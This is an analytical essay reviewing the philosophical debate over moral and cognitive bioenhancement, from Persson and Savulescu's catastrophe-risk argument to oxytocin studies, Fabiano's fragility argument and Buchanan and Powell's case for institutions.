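*risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Yearly chance for each | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years |
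|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1% | 9.5% |

These numbers are invented, since nobody knows *n* or *p*, but they show that a chance far too small to notice in any one person can become a serious risk in a large group. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu cite the astronomer Martin Rees, whose informed guess in 2003 was that civilisation had no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century. Spread evenly over those years, the risk is about 0.7 per cent a year, which is close to the first row.

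If access grows tenfold, *p*, the chance that each person causes the catastrophe, must fall by 90 per cent to keep the total risk the same, as in the last row. Cognitive enhancement could widen access a great deal. Suppose causing the catastrophe requires an IQ above 145. If everyone gained 6.5 points, about the gain from choosing among ten embryos, nearly four times as many people could cause it, and *p* would have to fall by about three-quarters. With a gain of 30 points, more than a hundred times as many could, and *p* would have to fall by over 99 per cent. Real access also depends on money, materials, training and accomplices, so it would probably grow more slowly.

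An average chance of one in 100 million can describe different populations. Everyone in the group of a million might have that chance, or 999,990 of them might never do such a thing while each of the other ten has a chance of one in 1,000. The yearly risk is 1 per cent in both cases. In the second case, though, making the 999,990 kinder would not directly reduce the risk. A treatment would have to reach the other ten, and if colleagues or the police caught nine of them in time, the risk would fall by 90 per cent without any treatment.

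Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that safe moral enhancements should be compulsory, because the people who most need them are the least likely to want them. Gibson (2020) notes in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* that their later work has moved away from this position, though in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* they still do not rule out imposing such enhancements, particularly on children.

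### What the formula leaves out

People do not act independently, since a war or a political crisis can make many of them more dangerous at once. Suppose that each of 10 million people has no chance of causing a catastrophe in nine years out of ten, and a one in 10 million chance in the tenth. Each person's average chance is still one in 100 million a year, but the risk of a catastrophe is 63 per cent in the bad year and zero in the others. That averages 6.3 per cent a year, less than the 9.5 per cent in the table. When the danger is concentrated in crises, a government would do better to prepare for them than to try to lower everyone's *p* a little.

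People also copy one another. Gibson compares immoral conduct to an infection and suggests that moral enhancement could work like a vaccine, protecting even people who refuse it once enough others have accepted it. For example, if each violent act prompted 1.5 others on average, making a third of people immune to this influence would reduce that to one, and making slightly more immune would cause the violence to die out. A voluntary programme might therefore be enough.

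This could work for conduct that spreads through imitation, such as gang violence or some terrorism. It is less reassuring about ultimate harm, which one person might cause without imitating anyone.

The formula also counts everyone as a possible attacker and leaves out defence. An advance that makes ten million people capable of an attack may also help others detect attacks, treat victims or secure the materials. If defenders stopped nine attempts in ten, they would offset a tenfold rise in access. Persson and Savulescu's claim that it is easier to harm than to help gives a reason to doubt that defence will keep pace, but whether it does depends on the particular technology, and the example of the car cannot settle that question.

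### Harm without malice

Harris pointed out that terrible weapons are dangerous in the hands of incompetent or stupid people as well as wicked ones. Persson and Savulescu agree. They had concentrated on malice to make the case for moral enhancement, but they claim only that better motives are necessary for safety, not sufficient.

Their more recent work pays more attention to recklessness. The philosopher William MacAskill is optimistic about the distant future partly because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept this difference in motives but do not share his optimism. People who favour themselves and those close to them can do great damage to others as a means to what they want or as a side effect of pursuing it. A government could start a devastating war to gain power or wealth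 without wanting anyone to suffer. Because there are more ways for things to go badly than well, mistakes with powerful technology are also much more likely to make things worse than better.

Counting accidents as well as deliberate harm makes the argument more plausible, since it no longer depends on there being people who want to destroy the world. But it also strengthens the case for cognitive enhancement, because people who foresee consequences better should have fewer accidents. For this reason, Persson and Savulescu now say that cognitive enhancement may be necessary too.

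Suppose that a million people each have a yearly chance of two in a billion of causing a catastrophe on purpose and eight in a billion of causing one by accident. Together they produce the 1 per cent risk in the first row of the table. If enhancement doubled the number of capable people and halved each person's chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, the risk would rise to about 1.2 per cent. If it cut that chance by three-quarters instead, the risk would fall to 0.8 per cent. Enhancement could therefore make the world safer without improving anyone's motives, provided that most of the danger comes from mistakes and abler people make far fewer of them.

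### Whether they want cognitive enhancement stopped

Harris interpreted Persson and Savulescu as wanting to delay cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was perfect, and many later writers have read them similarly. He objected that the delay would itself harm people. If enhanced scientists could cure a disease ten years sooner, everyone who died of it in those ten years would have died because of the delay.

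Persson and Savulescu's 2008 paper could be read as a call to halt cognitive enhancement, since it said there was a reason not to support it in the foreseeable future. But it also said there were reasons to support it and that it had not settled which side was stronger. Persson and Savulescu reject a halt outright. They think it would be incoherent, because moral enhancement is urgent and the science needed to develop it might depend on cognitive enhancement. They ask why people cannot have both, with some of the research that cognitive enhancement speeds up going towards improving people's motives.

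They made a stronger claim about technology in *The turn for ultimate harm* (2011), speculating that its progress has been for the worse overall since it first gave people the means of ultimate harm, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. But in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, they argue that people cannot give up advanced technology, because billions depend on it for a decent life.

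Harris's objection about delay counts against a moratorium, but Persson and Savulescu propose only a change in how societies divide their research effort. The objection has less force against that change, though scientists working on moral enhancement could still have worked on cancer instead.

### Whether moral enhancement needs the same science

*The turn for ultimate harm* was a reply to Elizabeth Fenton, who had argued in *The perils of failing to enhance* that the position defended in the reply led to a dilemma. Moral enhancement by drugs or genes will require large scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement might make possible. Pursuing cognitive enhancement gives dangerous people more power, but if societies hold back, they lose the means of making those people less dangerous.

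Fenton also thought that Persson and Savulescu undervalued the benefits of science. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery that it would be "almost crazy" to enter, with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. She answered that the gain is small only for people who already live well, and could be large for someone with a serious disease or a failed harvest. Humanity's survival might also depend on enhancement, for instance if it took abler scientists and economists to find a way to limit climate change in time.

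In her view, Persson and Savulescu's argument implies that intelligence has a best level, above which more of it does people more harm than good. Applying Bostrom and Ord's reversal test would then mean asking whether Persson and Savulescu would welcome a fall in intelligence. They could say no without having to show that the present level is ideal, because a fall would leave the weapons that already exist in the hands of less capable people.

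According to *The current debate*, a later paper on the exchange, Persson and Savulescu's reply largely succeeded but did not answer Fenton's point that moral enhancement needs the science that cognitive enhancement would speed up. The paper proposes combining the two in a single enhancement, so that nobody could take one without the other. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, however, Persson and Savulescu agree with Fenton on this point.

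The rest of the dilemma concerns timing. If cognitive enhancement arrives before moral enhancement, there will be a period in which people are more capable but no more moral. The longer that period lasts, the greater the chance of a catastrophe. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance is about 5 per cent over five years and 26 per cent over thirty. The period might never end, because nobody yet knows whether safe and effective moral enhancement is possible.

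### Whether minds and motives can improve separately

Harris thinks moral enhancement must largely consist of cognitive enhancement, since understanding can correct prejudices such as racism. Persson and Savulescu accept that cognitive enhancement helps, and would be content if it were enough. But they doubt it is, because people often know what is right and fail to do it.

In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Carter and Gordon question whether the two kinds of enhancement are distinct. They argue that enhancing someone's mind means aiming to make it flourish, which takes more than knowledge. In one of their examples, a man memorises sports statistics until he can no longer make everyday decisions or keep up his relationships. He knows more facts than most people, but his mind is not flourishing because he lacks wisdom. Most philosophers who write about wisdom think a wicked person cannot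 have it. If that is right, a complete cognitive enhancement would also make people morally better.

Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which involve emotions such as gratitude, anger and guilt. Many philosophers hold that emotions consist at least partly of judgements. Being angry with someone, for example, involves judging that they have done something wrong. If these philosophers are right, improving such emotions would also require changing how people think.

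This is a good objection to any policy that would ban everything "cognitive" and require everything "moral", but it does much less to reduce the danger. If developers raise test scores without improving wisdom, as tsvibt fears, a murderer with a better memory will be more dangerous whether or not philosophers would call the change a complete enhancement. Carter and Gordon do not claim that making people cleverer is enough to make them good.

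Their practical suggestion is more useful. They would judge each enhancement by its likely effects, including whether people would treat one another better and whether destructive technology would become more likely. Or a government could start from a particular threat and ask which traits contribute most to it. If the main worry were laboratory accidents, better concentration might help more than greater kindness, even though it would count as a cognitive enhancement. If the main worry were deliberate attack, it could make matters worse.

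### A plan for pursuing both

Gordon and Ragonese (2022), in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose a two-stage plan for pursuing cognitive and moral enhancement together. Like many others, they read Persson and Savulescu as wanting to delay cognitive enhancement. They add that this would also delay moral enhancement, which needs the same science, and call the result a "spinning wheel of delays". Under their plan, only researchers working on moral enhancement would get cognitive enhancements at first, under careful regulation. Once they had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone could volunteer for it, and only people who had taken it could receive cognitive enhancements.

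Some of the researchers might be dangerous. Gordon and Ragonese answer that people who want mass destruction are much rarer in a small, selected group than in the whole population, and that psychological screening would lower the risk further. The formula supports them. If 1,000 researchers each had a one in 100 million chance per year of causing mass destruction, their combined risk would be only one in 100,000 per year, even without screening.

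The enhancements could also leak to the public. If a million people obtained them and became as capable as the researchers, the yearly risk would return to 1 per cent. Gordon and Ragonese concede that they cannot rule this out, but think that going without moral enhancement is even more dangerous. This reply assumes that the research would succeed. If it failed, the world would have taken on the extra risk without gaining moral enhancement.

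They consider two further objections. The first is that discoveries come from teams, not brilliant individuals. They reply that better memory and concentration would also help people work together. The second is inequality, including Robert Sparrow's worry that morally enhanced people would gain too much political influence. Their answer is to offer moral enhancement to every volunteer, and they consider any remaining inequality a lesser danger than the one Persson and Savulescu describe.

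The plan suits drugs and devices for adults much better than genetic methods. But stimulants do so little for healthy people that there is currently little to give the researchers. Embryo selection offers a larger gain, but an embryo cannot volunteer for moral enhancement, and parents who accepted it for themselves would not make their child any kinder by doing so.

More seriously, the plan controls who becomes more intelligent but not who can use the resulting discoveries. If enhanced researchers published a cheap, simple way to make a dangerous technology, someone who had refused every enhancement could use it. Preventing this would require rules about publication and materials. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell prefer this kind of institutional remedy to changing people's motives biomedically.

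## Whether moral motives can be changed safely

Persson and Savulescu warn about increasing people's abilities without improving their motives, but the warning is of practical use only if somebody can improve motives. Trying to do so is also the clearest test of whether people understand human psychology well enough to alter it. A failed memory drug may leave people as forgetful as before, but a drug meant to make people kinder could make them favour their own group at everyone else's expense. The treatments studied so far have small, unreliable or mixed effects, and none has clearly made healthy people morally better.

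### Weakening a bad motive

Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, argues that a person could sometimes be right to choose moral enhancement, but not that anyone has a duty to develop it. The enhancement he defends would weaken what he calls "counter-moral emotions", which are either bad in themselves or interfere with good motives of every kind. A strong aversion to a racial group can distort someone's reasoning as well as block their sympathy, so people who value reason and people who value feeling should both welcome weakening it. His other example is impulsive aggression, though he accepts that it is sometimes useful, as when a bystander has to stop an attack.

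Douglas imagines a man called Smith who has some bad motives and can expect better ones if he takes a pill that weakens an emotion such as rage. He chooses freely and for the best possible reasons, and the pill has no side effects. Sandel's objection that enhancement shows too little acceptance of what people are given seems weak here, because Smith should not accept his bad motives. The pill also does not obviously make him less free. If rage keeps him from acting as he thinks he should, weakening it gives him more control.

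Smith's improvement could still tempt other people to exploit him. Suppose two fishermen, Jack and Jim, agree to limit their catch, and Jim can tell whether Jack is honest. If Jack is sure to overfish, Jim gets a payoff of 5 by keeping to the limit and only 1 by overfishing, so he keeps to it. If Jack becomes honest, Jim gets 10 by keeping to the limit and 11 by overfishing, so he overfishes. With slightly different numbers, Jack's honesty would lead Jim to keep to the limit too, and in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma it would not change what Jim does. Douglas concludes that moral enhancement would probably not increase free-riding overall, but he has no evidence about how common each situation is.

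His argument works well for a pill as precise as Smith's. It leaves open whether anyone can make one.

### What drugs and brain stimulation do

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and social bonding, once looked like the most promising candidate. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues (2005) gave men a nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo and had them play a game in which an investor could send up to 12 units of money to a stranger. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the stranger decided how much to give back. Of the 29 investors on oxytocin, 13 sent everything, compared with 6 of the 29 on the placebo.

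By 2015, six studies had failed to reproduce the result, according to the 2022 review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* The original study's senior author then helped run a large replication with a plan registered in advance, and reported in 2020 that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) describes two failed attempts to reproduce another well-known finding, that people on oxytocin were less careful to seal an envelope containing confidential information about themselves. These attempts ruled out a large effect but not a small one.

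Other experiments suggest that oxytocin makes people favour their own group. *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology of parochial altruism* describes three experiments by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues in which men on oxytocin showed more trust and generosity towards their own group than men on a placebo, but no more hatred or distrust of the rival group. *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members* (De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues, 2012) reports that, in a later game, the hormone made men less cooperative towards a rival group when members of their own group were at risk.

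The pattern is not uniform. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag*, a 2014 study, cites one experiment in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain and another in which it increased cooperation with both insiders and outsiders when the groups were not competing. *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* (Cherki, Winter and colleagues, 2024) links the effect to how a person's testosterone responds, so the same dose may affect people differently. Because earlier findings on trust failed to replicate, these findings also need large replications.

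Drugs that raise serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, seem to make people less willing to cause harm. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2015) let volunteers trade money against mildly painful electric shocks, some for themselves and some for a stranger. On a placebo, people gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger, compared with about 60 and 73 pence on a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram. The drug raised both amounts by almost the same proportion, which looks more like a stronger dislike of pain in general than greater altruism.

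Daria Knoch and colleagues (2006) used magnetic stimulation to disrupt part of the right prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, in men playing the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Men who received the stimulation accepted the lowest offers about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for men who received a sham treatment. The stimulated men still said the offers were unfair. Moral conduct can therefore change while moral judgement stays the same, but in this experiment the change made people less willing to stand up for fairness.

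Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine (2017) reviewed the evidence on four kinds of drug and three kinds of brain stimulation and concluded that moral enhancement is not feasible in the near future. Beta blockers reduce unconscious racial bias, which is close to what Douglas wants, but they dull other emotions too. Antidepressants that raise serotonin reduce aggression but have serious side effects, including a higher risk of suicide. Amphetamines increase motivation for bad actions as well as good ones. Some studies found that magnetic or electrical stimulation made people's answers to moral dilemmas more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm one person to save several. Dubljević and Racine found no evidence that electrodes deep in the brain affected moral behaviour.

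It is also unclear which answers to such dilemmas are better. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others*, a 2024 trial with 180 adults, found that people on oxytocin felt more guilt and shame about deliberate harm and were less willing to endorse harming someone for a greater good. Many people would call that an improvement, but Persson and Savulescu think people already worry too much about the harm they do and too little about the harm they fail to prevent. On their view, oxytocin might make things worse.

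Genetic methods look even less promising. *Moral judgment and hormones*, a 2022 systematic review, includes a study of 25 variants in the gene for the oxytocin receptor. Only one was associated with how utilitarian people's answers were. The association appeared again in a second sample, but its coefficient of 0.15 means the variant accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers.

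The best practical evidence for Douglas's case comes from medicine. In *Moral Neuroenhancement*, Earp, Douglas and Savulescu (2017) cite studies that used methylphenidate to treat violent offenders with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and similar work with aggressive children. These treatments target a recognised disorder that includes poor self-control. They give some reason to hope that drugs can weaken impulsive aggression, but little reason to think they could make ordinary people fairer or more generous.

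### How kinder people could make more hostile groups

A drug that reliably changed moral traits might be more dangerous than these weak ones. In *The fragility of moral traits to technological interventions*, Fabiano (2020) uses "deep moral enhancement" to mean either a large change to a general trait, such as empathy, or a small change that many people undergo. A drug that removed a judge's racial bias everywhere would count, but one that only stopped the judge from noticing race in court would not.

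He calls a trait fragile if the results of changing it are likely to differ widely from what people reasonably expected. This meaning is narrower than a society's tendency to fail. He compares changing such a trait to handing a toddler a china plate. Nobody can say how the plate will break, but it can break in more ways than a soft toy can. His argument has four steps.

1. A drug that makes individuals more cooperative could make groups less so.
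2. More generally, a trait that is good in one person can have the opposite effect when many people have it.
3. Changes to what people want to want can reinforce themselves, and people may refuse to reverse them.
4. Moral traits have a complicated and accidental history, which suggests that they are easily upset.

*Conclusion:* deep moral enhancement carries more risk than most attempts to improve bodies or intellects.

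The first step in Fabiano's argument addresses the hope that moral enhancement would help prevent nuclear war and climate change. Those problems require countries to cooperate, but a drug acts on individuals, who mostly cooperate with their own group. Fabiano cites research showing that groups with the most internal cooperation tend to cooperate least with other groups. He also relies on the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who simulated small Stone Age bands. Bands whose members helped one another but would not fight outsiders lost ground to bands whose members helped one another and fought outsiders, so helpfulness and hostility could only have evolved together. If the same parts of the brain support both, a drug may not be able to strengthen one without the other.

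A made-up case shows how changing moral motives could go wrong. Two rival countries have 100 people each, and anyone can give 1 to their country's army. Each unit given brings that country benefits worth 2, shared equally, and does damage worth 3 to the other country. At first everyone is selfish, and nobody gives because a giver would get back only 0.02. Then everyone takes a drug that makes them care about their compatriots as much as themselves. Giving 1 to bring their country 2 now seems worthwhile, so everyone gives. Each country gives 100, gains 200 and suffers damage of 300, which leaves each person 2 worse off than when everyone was selfish.

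In this case, people give as long as they count a foreigner's loss as less than a third of a compatriot's, so they don't have to hate foreigners. Greater loyalty to their own group could therefore be enough to fuel an arms race. This makes De Dreu's finding that oxytocin increased love of one's own group but not hatred of others less reassuring.

The obvious remedy is a drug that makes people care less about group membership. Fabiano doubts that it would work, because people who show little group loyalty today are mostly individualists who care about their own gains, and people who cooperate with everyone are rare. But some do exist, so a person can have little group loyalty and still cooperate. The evolutionary model explains why universal kindness did not spread in the Stone Age, but a treatment might still produce it now. Fabiano's example is a good reason to test how a drug affects relations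 between rival groups before anyone distributes it, but it does not show that every cooperation drug would fail.

### When kindness protects cheats

The second step applies the same reasoning to other traits. In a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Fabiano notes that many people will punish a cheat who has not harmed them, even when doing so leaves them worse off. This helps sustain cooperation. But people who care more about others' welfare are also less willing to hurt others, even those who deserve it, and raising serotonin seems to have this effect.

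A small change in how often people punish cheats can make cheating worthwhile. Suppose a cheat gains 10 and loses 20 if someone punishes them. If people punish 60 per cent of cheats, a cheat loses 2 on average. If kinder people punish only 40 per cent, a cheat gains 2. Unlike in the case of Jack and Jim, nobody needs to know who has taken the drug, because cheats only have to notice that punishment has become rarer.

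Fabiano also links altruism to agreeableness, which seems to make people more likely to obey unjust orders. Many volunteers obeyed such orders in Stanley Milgram's experiments, when an experimenter told them to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. A dictator might find it easier to rule a population that was more obedient and more loyal to its own group. This part of the argument is more speculative because it relies on several loose correlations between traits, and a drug that changed one trait might not change the others.

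### Changing what people want to want

The third step concerns higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. For example, someone may want a cigarette but wish they didn't. Fabiano thinks a general trait such as cooperativeness involves such a desire, so changing the trait also changes how a person judges further changes to it.

His example is a man called Steve, who thinks all violence is wrong but sometimes feels violent impulses when he sees injustice. Steve takes a pill to become less aggressive. He now finds violence even worse and despises his remaining doubts, so he takes another pill to get rid of them. After enough pills, he thinks that no number of happy lives could make up for the violence in the world, and he would welcome human extinction. The original Steve would never have taken a pill that did this all at once.

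Stopping after one pill might not be safe either. In another version of the story, Steve becomes only a little less aggressive, but he also loses some of his outrage at world poverty and does less about it. Before the pill he would have wanted that outrage back, but now it seems to him too close to violence, so he refuses to reverse the change even though he could. Fabiano calls the change irreversible for this reason.

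Douglas has suggested, in reply to such arguments, that people who want a stronger change after trying a mild one may know something that others do not. Fabiano answers that a drug can bias the judgement people would use to assess it. This is a more serious form of Blackford's difficulty about changed standards, because the treatment is meant to change those standards directly.

Whether Steve's values would keep shifting without limit depends on how large each change is compared with the one before. Suppose the first pill moves him 10 points towards pacifism. If each change makes him want another half as large, he ends up 20 points from where he began, but if each makes him want another just as large, he never stops. Fabiano gives no reason to expect the second pattern rather than the first, and most people have other values, such as love of their families, that would hold them back. Drugs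 that wear off are safer because Steve would regularly return to his old values and could decide again whether to take them, so the argument is most worrying for implants and genetic changes that act all the time.

In the last step, Fabiano thinks that accidents of evolution and culture have left many marks on moral traits. He compares these traits to a book that a dog has stolen and buried, which keeps every bite and stain even after a wash. The blood's ability to carry oxygen is more like a buried wedding ring, which washing restores to how it looked before. Athletes can improve that ability with a single drug, erythropoietin.

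This is the weakest step. One of Fabiano's examples is that marriage customs vary widely between societies, though everyone has the same oxytocin receptor. This shows that culture can change morals a great deal without any change in the brain's chemistry, but not that changing the chemistry would have large or surprising effects.

### One moral strength out of balance

Agar (2015), in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, also thinks that attempts to raise moral motivation well above normal will almost inevitably make it worse. He accepts that a treatment could in principle give everyone the moral outlook of Rachel Carson, the American writer who warned of the dangers of pesticides. But he expects drugs to strengthen particular capacities that contribute to moral judgement, such as empathy, rather than improve judgement directly, and good judgement depends on a balance among those capacities.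 Correcting an isolated defect, such as a psychopath's lack of empathy, seems safer to him.

Empathy is an example of what he means. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will mail in a great deal of money to prolong one little girl's life, but hardly react to news that a hospital's decline will cause some preventable deaths. If a donor can pay either for one named child's operation or for a clinic that would save five strangers, more empathy may make the donor more likely to choose the child.

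Drake (2016), in *Is moral bioenhancement dangerous?*, replies that strengthening one capacity need not make judgement worse, since it may make someone better at one part of morality. Persson and Savulescu's criticism of ordinary judgement supports this reply. As Drake summarises it, people favour the near future, are indifferent to suffering on a large scale, and overlook small contributions to a shared harm. If ordinary judgement is already unbalanced, strengthening a weak capacity could make it more balanced. But a developer would have to know which capacity was weak in each person, because someone already overwhelmed by sympathy does not need more of it.

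Earp, Douglas and Savulescu accept that turning a single emotion up or down is unreliable. They would rather strengthen people's ability to recognise when empathy is appropriate and to feel or suppress it accordingly. No drug does this on its own, so they suggest using drugs to support moral teaching, with the learner's consent, good evidence of safety, and room for the learner to reflect on the lessons. They compare this to Amazonian ceremonies in which people drink ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic brew, under a shaman's guidance. Interest in the idea has grown enough that Streicher, Register and colleagues plan to review the ethical arguments (*Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, 2025). But a shaman or teacher with bad values could use the same method, and the drug would make the lesson more persuasive whether or not it was true.

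Fabiano's own remedy also depends on balance. In his doctoral thesis, *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (2018), he proposes enhancing virtues, meaning stable patterns of thought, feeling and conduct that lead to good results. Enhancing altruism would have to increase it to the right degree and towards the right people, without weakening anger at unfairness or the will to punish cheats. The enhancement would also have to fit what scientists know about moral psychology, make sense to people with different moral theories, preserve the person's identity, and take account of effects on groups. He returned to the proposal in *Virtue theory for moral enhancement* (2021).

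Fabiano thinks deep moral enhancement would be extremely desirable with such safeguards. His proposal suggests a useful experiment in which researchers would give a drug to whole teams and see whether the teams still punished cheats and how they treated their rivals, instead of testing whether it makes one person more generous in a laboratory game. But the proposal describes what a treatment should achieve without showing how to achieve it. A courageous person is bold in some situations and cautious in others, and no existing drug can adjust its effects to the situation.

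### Who would control the treatment

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), thinks that even a treatment that worked would give some people power over others. Savulescu and Persson had imagined a "God machine" that stopped people from forming seriously immoral intentions and otherwise left them alone. They argued that people who never came close to forming such intentions would remain free. Sparrow answers with the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still not free because the master could interfere at any time, and whoever controlled the God machine would be in the same position as the master.

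This objection applies to programmes that some people impose on others. Sparrow accepts that people who change their own motives may become more independent, so the objection hardly applies to Douglas's Smith. But many of the people who most needed a voluntary programme would not join it, and a compulsory one, which Persson and Savulescu once favoured, would create the power that Sparrow fears.

Sparrow also expects abuse, because making people docile is probably easier than making them just, and more useful to an authoritarian government. If a test supposedly showed that some citizens were morally superior, they might ask for extra votes. Even a bogus test could work, because rulers who already believed in their own merit would welcome it, and others would find it hard to disprove when nobody agrees on what being more moral means. Courts and elections could restrain such a programme, as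 they restrain the police, but only in countries where they already work well.

### The comparison with education and medicine

Defenders of moral enhancement reply that people already change one another's motives without fully understanding how. Parents and schools teach children to share and tell the truth, often before the children can follow the reasons. Laws against discrimination may affect what people feel as well as what they do. If imperfect knowledge ruled out moral enhancement, it would seem to rule out moral education too.

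Education also shapes moral motives, but it differs from a powerful drug in ways that matter for safety. Fabiano points out that education rarely makes large, lasting changes to a person's basic traits, which limits the damage when teachers are wrong. Families and schools also teach different things, so their mistakes vary, while a drug taken by a whole population could produce the same mistake everywhere. Pupils can also argue back. Sparrow, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, holds that teachers must be ready to justify what they teach, whereas someone who changes another person's brain treats that person as an object to adjust. The contrast is less sharp for infants, and some education is little more than conditioning. But the worst cases, such as children trained to inform on their parents, are also a reason to worry about what governments do when they set out to remake people's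 motives.

Psychiatry may be a closer comparison. Douglas notes that doctors use fairly crude drugs to subtly change mood and thought, and that this seems acceptable if they proceed cautiously and can change course. That standard could allow a short-acting drug for a volunteer with violent impulses, but not a permanent change to millions of people.

Even with one volunteer, a doctor would need a way to notice mistakes that doesn't rely on the patient's own report. A depressed patient can often say that a drug is making things worse. But if Steve lost his outrage at poverty, he would report that he felt better, and the doctor would not hear from the people he had stopped helping.

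## Whether better institutions and psychological knowledge should come first

If nobody can yet improve people's motives safely, it may seem sensible to commit to understanding human psychology and improving governments and schools before enhancing anyone. This order makes sense if institutions can achieve much of what people expect from enhancement, and if waiting would do less harm than a mistake.

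### Morality that responds to circumstances

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), accept that human morality evolved in small groups that competed with one another, but deny that this makes it rigid. They compare it to the armour of some water fleas, which grows only if the flea detects a predator's chemicals while developing. Armour takes resources to grow, so a flea in safe water does better without it. In the same way, people who grow up among signs of danger from outsiders tend to limit their moral concern to their own group, while people who grow up in safety can extend it much further. These signs include infectious disease, scarcity and alarming beliefs about other groups. Propaganda can spread such beliefs even when there is no danger.

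On this view, how a trait evolved is a poor guide to how easily people can change it. Some genetic diseases appear in almost any environment although they are not adaptations, and some habits learned from culture are very hard to change. Morality may have evolved among hunter-gatherers but may still respond strongly to laws and schools.

Buchanan and Powell would therefore change the circumstances. They want the rule of law, democracy, trade and peaceful ways of settling disputes. They also want sanitation and vaccination, which would remove signs of disease, and more reliable ways for a society to form its beliefs, so that propaganda has less effect. According to Calderini (2023), in *Allen Buchanan, Our Moral Fate (2020)*, Buchanan's later book *Our Moral Fate* similarly holds that better institutions are the best way to shape morality from now on.

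They also doubt that drugs could address the causes of the worst problems. Much American resistance to climate policy, for example, comes from a belief that the evidence is weak or a hoax, and from distrust of scientists. A drug that increased empathy would not change whom people trust. A worldwide programme would also have to persuade dictators and terrorist groups to take the drug, and their present outlook gives them little reason to.

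This is an argument against relying on moral enhancement. It does not show that making people cleverer would be a mistake, or that better institutions must come first. Buchanan and Powell think institutions deserve most of the effort, but have no objection in principle to using biomedical methods alongside them.

### How Britain ended slavery

One of their main examples is Britain's abolition of the slave trade and then of slavery in its empire. In the late eighteenth century, Britain was one of the leading slave-trading nations. Campaigners formed a national committee against the trade in 1787, and in 1792 alone they sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures. Many families gave up West Indian sugar. War with France and the influence of merchants and planters delayed reform, but Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

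In the winter of 1831–32, tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica. The Reform Act of 1832 then gave more British men the vote and weakened the planters in Parliament. In 1833 Parliament passed a law to free about 800,000 people in the colonies, though most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

When Parliament abolished slavery, it paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending, and gave the enslaved people nothing. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain lost nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year and about 5,000 lives in its sixty-year campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Buchanan and Powell think losses like these show that people can act on a more inclusive morality, not just profess it.

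The example is good evidence that conduct can change greatly without any change in biology. Only 46 years separate the first national committee from the law of 1833, which is far too short for genetic change to explain the difference. The example is weaker evidence for the comparison with water fleas, because Parliament banned the trade during a long war with Napoleon's France, when Britain was under serious threat from outsiders. A defender could reply that the threat came from the French and not from Africans, but would then need to explain which threats narrow people's concern.

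Institutions may not always deliver as quickly as they did with abolition. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'*, point out that such victories can look sudden even though the norms and informal institutions behind them took a very long time to develop. The abolition campaigners already had a parliament to petition, newspapers and a network of churches. A country without these might need much longer than 46 years.

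Ending slavery took violence as well as argument, above all in the American Civil War, which killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Fabiano (2020) suggests in *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?* that abolitionists might have prevented the war if they had been able to offer a technology that helped defenders of slavery see enslaved people as their equals. But the slaveholders would have had to agree to use it. They had a great deal of money at stake, and Southern states were already suppressing abolitionist writing, so those states would probably have banned the technology too.

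### What safety does not supply

Persson and Savulescu have replied to Buchanan and Powell twice. In *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement* (2017), they describe their proposal as "cautious". They claim only that biomedical methods are likely to be indispensable alongside education and better institutions, not that these methods would be the most effective. This brings the two sides closer, though they still disagree about how much institutions can achieve without biomedical methods.

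Persson and Savulescu (2019) argue in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* that safety removes hostility but does not by itself create concern for others. Two countries that stop fighting may begin to trade and treat each other well because they benefit from it, but this gives neither a reason to help a third country that has nothing to sell. Future generations are in the worst position, since people alive now cannot trade with them.

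Many moral failings are not responses to danger. People favour their relatives and friends even in the richest societies, where families still compete for top jobs and high status. Short-sightedness and indifference to large numbers of unseen victims do not depend on outside threats either. Persson and Savulescu think these tendencies evolved, so they would largely persist even if threats from outsiders were removed.

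Buchanan and Powell answer that institutions already restrain some of these tendencies. Many employers have rules against hiring relatives, and a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to think about future harm even if no one there becomes kinder. They add that the threat of punishment affects behaviour much more than oxytocin does.

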